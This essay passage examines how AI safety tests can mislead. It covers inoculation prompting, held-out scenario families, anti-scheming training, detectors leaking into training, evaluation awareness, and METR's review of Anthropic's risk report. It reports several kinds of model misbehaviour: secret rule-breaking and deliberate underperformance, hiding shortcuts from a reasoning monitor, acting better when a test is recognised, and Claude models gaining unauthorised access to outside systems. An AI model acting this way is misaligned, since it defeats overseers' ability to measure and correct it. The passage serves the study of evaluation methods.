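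Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, a repair that MacDiarmid and colleagues had found effective. During training, developers add an instruction that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn it as a general habit. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learnt from its own false answers to trivia questions. The repaired model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions under two instructions that resembled the training instruction, but 11.6% of its answers were harmful under the exact training instruction. These experiments used supervised examples instead of reinforcement learning, so they don't refute Anthropic's result. They do show why a repaired model needs tests that resemble the data that caused the problem.

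### Keeping whole families of scenarios out of training

If a developer writes 1,000 prompts about deleted software tests, trains on 800 and holds out 200, a perfect score on the 200 doesn't show whether the model also stopped inventing spreadsheet figures. To test that, the held-out cases have to come from scenario families left out of training, where a family is a group of cases that share a setting, a temptation and a type of failure. Families may also differ in conversation length. The Anthropic post that Ryan describes warns that a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth.

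In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe how researchers at Scale AI trained models to admit when a hint in the question had influenced their answer. One such hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favours option A. The researchers then tested the models on types of hint not used in training, so a model that had only learnt to mention professors would have failed.

The most thorough test of this kind is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers do not want. As a stand-in for scheming, the team measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught two OpenAI models written principles against such behaviour and trained them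 to reason about those principles before acting.

They tested the result on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, chosen to be far from the training cases. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The team also applied the training to models that already had a harmful goal. The improvement largely carried over, but further adversarial testing still found some covert behaviour.

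A fall from 13% to 0.4% on unfamiliar scenarios is much better evidence than the same fall on the training cases would be. How far that evidence generalises depends more on the number of families tested than on the number of runs. Suppose a model behaved perfectly in 26 families drawn independently from all those it might meet. By the same calculation as for single cases, it could still misbehave in up to 11% of families, however many prompts each one contains. The actual 26 evaluations were not drawn at random, because people can only write tests for situations they can imagine.

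The models' written reasoning also often included statements that the situation looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness of being tested and more common when they reduced it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

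### Keeping the detector out of training

Every safety test also needs a detector (a person, a program or another model) to decide whether a response counts as misbehaviour. If developers use the same detector to train and score a model, the model may learn to pass the detector's checks while still misbehaving. New scenarios do not reveal this, because the same detector scores them.

Google observed this by accident when it penalised a model for taking shortcuts during training and mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. Over the course of training, hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that Google associates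 with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If actual shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those taken silently would rise from 11 to 46, while those mentioned openly would fall from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the wording would therefore report a 61% improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and mentioning nearly as many as before.

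In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the fall. Google analysed one small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. The features it counted are also only indirect signs of a shortcut. Still, the two measures moved in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if the training had simply made the model more honest.

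Test designers should therefore score a repaired model with at least one detector that had no role in the repair, preferably one that examines different evidence. Here, inspecting the solutions revealed what reading the reasoning had missed. In a passage reproduced in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use their alerts to find and repair weak points in its training environments.

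Even that passes some information from the detector to the model, although far less than a direct penalty does. OpenAI similarly tracks warnings about misbehaviour during reinforcement learning and considers them when deciding whether to continue or change a run. Warnings are useful only if someone is allowed to act on them. But a developer who repeatedly keeps the version with the fewest warnings is using the detector as a validation set, and so needs a different detector for the final assessment.

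### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A withheld family or detector cannot help if the model recognises tests in general, which is called evaluation awareness. A scenario the model has never seen can still look like a test because the data are too tidy or an obstacle seems to have been put there on purpose. Evaluation awareness weakens the usual defence against an adaptivity gap, since a model that behaves better whenever it notices a test will also do so on new cases.

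*EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use when asked, using 13 benchmarks as the tests. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test example as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored above 0.75. Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks.

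These values still leave room for many mistakes. If a model's ratings of tests and of real tasks both follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.75 means it can correctly classify about 68% of an equal mix of the two, and an AUROC of 0.95 means it can correctly classify about 88%.

Recognising a test when asked also differs from noticing one unprompted. Counting how often models mention a test gives only a lower limit on how often they notice it, because models that answer without a reasoning step mention it less than 1% of the time, whether or not they have noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of six open-weight models. The classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. It may have picked up differences in style that the models never use, so this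 result does not show that those differences affect the models' behaviour.

A short formula shows how much recognition could distort a safety score. If a model recognises a share a of the tests, misbehaves at rate f when it does and at rate g when it doesn't, the observed rate is

af + (1 − a)g.

Schoen and colleagues measured a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% for o3 after training, down from 13%. Assuming the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, its rate on the other tests would be 0.8% if it recognised half of the tests, and 4% if it recognised 90%. Recognition alone could explain the whole fall only if the trained model recognised about 97% of the tests.

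That seems unlikely for a 2025 model. A model with an AUROC of 0.95 could recognise 97% of tests only if it also mistook about a third of real tasks for tests, and it would presumably behave well on those tasks too. So the training probably reduced covert actions in situations that o3 took to be real, but the true rate in those situations could be several times the measured 0.4%.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's score. OpenAI compared test cases with similar situations in production, for models that often reason about how they are being assessed, and found that these models respected warnings more often in production than in the tests. Models may treat a warning in an artificial setting as part of a puzzle they are supposed to solve, and OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's idea of what a test measures does help explain the gap. Models that did better on the tests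 also tended to do better in production, so the tests still helped tell models apart even though the rates they measured differed from those in production.

The problem will probably grow, because a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. thezvi judges that evaluation awareness is much higher in Gemini 4 Argon than in its predecessors, though the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results.

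### Tests drawn from real use

Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real work. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now starts some scenarios from transcripts of its staff using the models and runs them on realistic infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect, so it cannot be sure how much the added realism helps.

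Monitoring actual use avoids the need to imitate it, and can reveal failures that no one thought to test for. The 80% fall in Carbon's alerts was measured this way. But such monitoring counts only the failures it can detect, and the amount of real work that prompts misbehaviour may change between periods. Running both models on a random sample of the same tasks would make the comparison fairer, if the tasks can be repeated safely.

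Four incidents at Anthropic show how hard it is to search such records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August because the scan had missed the set of transcripts that contained it.

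It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is a strong result for incidents of that kind. But the first pass was built from a failure already seen, so it could have missed a different sort of incident in the same records.

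Automated auditing instead looks for new failures. OpenAI uses AI agents that try to make a model misbehave, and so can generate far more scenarios than people could write. Scenarios invented after the model's training are also fresh cases. As with other adversarial tests, the number of failures found does not show how often the model misbehaves in use. The scenarios may also cover only a few kinds of failure. Evaluators could check this by hiding several kinds of known fault in test models and counting how many kinds the auditor finds.

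### How Anthropic argues its case, and METR's answer

Since no test covers everything, developers have begun to combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates known from unknown misbehaviour, and divides the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For the pervasive kind, it relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, and tests of the current models. For known and context-dependent problems, it also relies on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than Anthropic expects.

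The nonprofit evaluator METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

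Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR says that no conclusion changed during Anthropic's checks before publication. The criticism is therefore hard to dismiss as uninformed. The agreement that risk was low depends largely on the limited capability of the models METR judged, so it will weaken as new generations become more capable.
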